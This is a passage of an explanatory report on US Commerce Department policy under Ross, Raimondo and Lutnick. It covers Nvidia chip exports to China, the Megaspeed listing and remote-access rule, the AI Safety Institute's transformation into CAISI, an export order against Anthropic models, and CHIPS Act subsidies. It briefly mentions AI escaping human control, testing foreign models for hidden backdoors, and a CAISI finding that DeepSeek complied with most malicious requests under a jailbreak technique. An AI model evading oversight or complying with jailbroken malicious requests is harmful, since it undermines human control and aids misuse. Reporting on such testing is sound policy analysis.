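Lutnick argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to switch away, while a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Huang made the same case, and *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that he largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick. The argument has some merit, since years of code written for Nvidia's software are hard to move, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market did collapse after the bans.

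China could become dependent on American chips only if its companies bought them, and a government already subsidizing its own chipmakers was unlikely to accept that dependence. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the H20, and they then discouraged companies from ordering it. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and that it helped prompt the campaign against the chip.

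As a result, Nvidia sold few chips to China. Its H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or between 3,000 and 5,000 chips at the usual estimates of $10,000 to $15,000 each. It had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that included the April ban, before the ban took effect. Nvidia said in late February 2026 that the United States had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would allow them in.

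The argument also fits the H20 better than the H200. In July 2025 Lutnick stressed how far the H20 was behind Nvidia's best products, but the H200 was only one generation behind when Trump approved it. If Chinese companies are as short of chips as BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output suggests, large sales of H200s would mostly give them more computing power now, and the hoped-for dependence would come later, if at all. On this evidence, the case for selling H200s is weak.

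For Chinese companies, renting computing power may have mattered more than buying chips. Rogelberg, citing the New York Times, describes a $7 billion deal in which the American company Oracle would lease computing power to the Chinese company Tencent. When officials asked Oracle to cancel the deal, Kessler said Lutnick was concerned that cancellation would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. That is at least twenty times the number of H20s Nvidia seems to have sold in the autumn of 2025.

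### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and its customers include Chinese companies. American investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China, which it denies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

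The scandal raised the question of why Commerce had not restricted the company. Caputo and Curi reported, citing six unnamed sources, that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump sided with the other cabinet members present, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back." A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick at an earlier meeting that day, and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

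Bessent said publicly that Treasury, State and the Pentagon had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen." Those three departments could formally have outvoted Commerce, but Commerce chairs the committee that decides who goes on the list, and BIS publishes its decisions.

Commerce and the Justice Department responded with a joint timeline, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, under Raimondo, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

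Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, cited reports that Commerce had suspended its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). The chronology shows that the department looked into Megaspeed, but not why the listing took another seventeen months. To explain the delay, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it."

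On 16 November BIS released a rule on renting computing power. Since 2009 it had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule regulates shipments of the chips instead. A company needs a license to ship them anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

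The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

It is unclear from the public record how much of the remote access rule is Lutnick's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the rule to others, describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. But before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said that Commerce was completing it. Commerce staff may have prepared a draft that the White House and Treasury then took over.

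BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering any item subject to the EAR. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Investigations in Singapore and the United States continue.

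Lutnick first agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. After its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him, the committee arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for 17 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). On 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would instead appear at a public hearing on 17 December. Cantwell has asked for her committee to join the hearing.

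BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, and data centers that already exceed the limit have until mid-February to get a license. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. If it became law, a commerce secretary could not withdraw the policy. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses to export AI chips to China and having Commerce track where exported chips end up.

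## How did the secretaries approach AI risk and domestic chip production?

Export controls mainly address the worry that China will overtake the United States in AI or use American chips for its armed forces. People could also misuse AI, for example to plan a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, or AI systems could pursue goals their developers never intended and escape human control. All three secretaries talked about China, but they said much less about misuse and very little about losing control of AI.

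### What each secretary said

Ross talked about technology mainly as a contest between national industries. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross* (2018), he accused China of forcing companies to hand over technology and of infiltrating American companies, universities and national laboratories. That November, he told a competitiveness forum that "economic security determines national security, and technology will determine future economic security," but he didn't mention AI.

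Ross seems to have made no public statement about individuals misusing AI or about AI escaping control. The closest he came was his 2019 condemnation of repression in Xinjiang, which concerned a government's use of surveillance technology. Few politicians discussed either danger at the time, and OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after he left office.

Raimondo touched on all three worries. In December 2023 she said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and could not let it catch up. The next month she told Reuters that neither China nor non-state actors should be able to train models on American cloud services. Her fullest statement was *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, delivered in San Francisco in November 2024. In it she called AI "a technology like no other in human history," asked why anyone would choose to let it replace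 people, and warned her audience against sleepwalking into their own undoing. This is the closest any of the three secretaries came to the worry about control, though she had mass unemployment in mind at least as much as AI that people can't control.

Lutnick had stated no public positions on AI policy before his confirmation hearing, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2025). In a podcast interview two months later, he called for tighter controls on open-source models and for American companies to lead security audits of firms like DeepSeek (Benzinga's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Sounds Alarm On AI Threats*). He sounded more relaxed by September 2026, when he argued that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, learn from American ones. "It's teacher-student," he said in Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). A model trained on another model's answers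 may well stay behind it, but that is relevant only to the race with China. Lutnick seems to have said nothing in public about AI systems escaping control.

### What Biden ordered Commerce to do

President Biden gave the department its largest role in AI safety on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order singled out powerful models that could help non-experts make weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight." Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to tell Commerce about their plans, their protections for the model's weights, and their safety test results. The department based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

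| Task | What Commerce had done by January 2025 | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Surveyed companies in 2024 and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports | No |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed a rule in January 2024 | No |
| Standards and testing guidelines | Published guidance on generative AI and secure development, but left guidance on misuse in draft | Partly |
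| Study of open-weight models | Published a report in July 2024 | Yes |

The study of open-weight models advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them yet. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so that advice depends on spotting a dangerous capability before release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies could still choose to follow the published guidance, but neither proposed rule had taken effect, so the government had no standing requirement for them to report large training runs.

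### The AI Safety Institute

Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at a summit in Britain two days after Biden signed the order. She put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. Its job was to develop ways to test advanced models, carry out the tests, and write guidance for developers. AISI had an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 organizations, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

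In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let AISI test major models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raimondo gave her San Francisco speech at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members were nine countries and the European Union.

All of this was voluntary. AISI could not demand a model or delay a release, and if it found a dangerous capability, it could only tell the company and advise a fix. That made it easy for companies to cooperate, but gave AISI the least influence over any company that refused.

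### Lutnick's new center

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This criticism was odd because AISI's standards were not binding.

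Much of the work continued under CAISI, which kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The name no longer included "safety," and the international network has since dropped the word too. Wired had reported in March that NIST had already removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the consortium's members.

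In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) called the name change a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie welcomed it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name."

CAISI's testing is consistent with MacKenzie's reading. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what a model could do. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's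 *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*).

Carvao has the stronger argument about priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI, competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None was about AI escaping control. A focus on "demonstrable" risks also tends to exclude dangers that no one has yet seen happen.

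CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models served both safety and competition. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that summer.

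### Lutnick's order to Anthropic

Lutnick used his export powers to take his most forceful action on the dangers of a particular model. In a June 2026 letter, he ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June.

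This went further than the control on model weights in Raimondo's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered sending the weights themselves abroad. People who use Claude over the internet never receive its weights.

An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Two weeks after the suspension, Lutnick let some companies and agencies use Mythos 5, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

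The episode shows that a secretary can stop a model's release within days, which AISI never could. But Lutnick acted by letter, without a published standard that other companies could check their models against. Politics also makes his motives harder to judge. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reports that Anthropic had already been fighting the administration over national security and AI safeguards, and quotes Lutnick in September as saying that the company was "back on the right side."

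### A small center without a leader

The department hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation in July, after three months in the job (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to establish the center in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called even that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

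In the autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The remit on NIST's CAISSI page repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI."

Commerce may also be losing control of the center. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while defenders hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money and influence.

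According to the same story, the center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had ceased. By early December, however, NIST was listing new CAISSI documents on methods. One covers how to prepare for incidents while training and testing advanced models, which is closer to the worry about control than anything on the March list.

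The White House has taken the lead on broader safety policy. In August it finalized a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed under a separate White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will choose and pay the auditors, and no Commerce rule requires the companies to hire them.

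### Raimondo's chip factories

Raimondo's other large project was to make advanced chips in the United States. When Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, Taiwan made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and American factories made almost none. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore have cut off the supply of these chips to American AI companies and other buyers.

Raimondo ranked the CHIPS Act above export controls, which don't give the United States more chips. In February 2024 she said the country could not lead in AI without making leading-edge chips, and set a goal of producing about 20 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030.

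The act provided $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies. The four largest awards went to these companies:

| Company | Maximum grant | Main sites | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Processors, and a foundry for other designers |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | Arizona | Makes Nvidia's AI chips |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | New York, Idaho | The only American maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
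| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas | Advanced processors for other designers |

Commerce paid the grants in installments as companies reached agreed milestones. Recipients could not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and those with large grants had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Raimondo's department signed the four contracts in November and December 2024. Most of the money was still unpaid when she left, which gave Lutnick room to bargain.

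### Lutnick's stakes and tariffs

Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that some of the grants seemed "overly generous" and that he was renegotiating them. His main example was TSMC, which had raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion for the same $6.6 billion grant. But TSMC announced the increase while Trump was threatening tariffs on chips and orders for AI processors were growing quickly, so the renegotiation was probably only part of the reason.

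Intel's deal changed the most. On 22 August 2025, Trump announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company, after Lutnick had argued on television that taxpayers should get shares for their money. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It used $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military, so it had already promised Intel nearly all of this money.

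Taxpayers now gain if Intel's shares rise. In return, Commerce gave up the construction milestones, its best means of making Intel build the factories, though it kept some limits on buybacks and foreign expansion. The deal also did little about Intel's larger problem, which is that its foundry has too few outside customers. The government now profits from exports that BIS has to license, as it does with its cut of H200 sales.

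Lutnick also relied on tariffs. Under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, the president can tax imports that the commerce secretary finds threaten national security. The Commerce Department began investigating chips in April 2025, and in August Trump threatened a tariff of about 100 percent, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25 percent on a few advanced chips, including H200s bound for China. He exempted chips for American data centers because taxing them would have raised costs for the AI companies he wanted to help.

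The threat of larger tariffs remained useful in negotiations. In a deal with Taiwan that month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and those building chip factories there could import set quantities of chips without paying the section 232 tariffs. Lutnick said he wanted to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. He mostly used the prospect of tariffs to push companies to build in the United States, whereas Raimondo had used subsidies that covered part of their construction costs.

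Lutnick continued to award CHIPS money, some of it for technologies other than AI processors. In October 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in research awards to four companies working on energy semiconductors (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026)). It also signed a $500 million research award with SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company.

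### What the money has built

TSMC's first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometer chips in late 2024, under Raimondo, and a year later it produced the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. Intel's newest Arizona factory started production in 2025. Both companies began building these factories before signing their CHIPS contracts and before Lutnick took office. Micron expects the first output from its new Idaho factory in 2027, and Intel has delayed its Ohio site until at least 2030.

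An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to its HBM, and TSMC has done most of that work in Taiwan. The South Korean company SK hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, with a CHIPS grant of up to $458 million that Raimondo's department awarded in her last weeks in office. Until enough packaging capacity opens in America, a blockade of Taiwan could still hold up AI chips made in Arizona.
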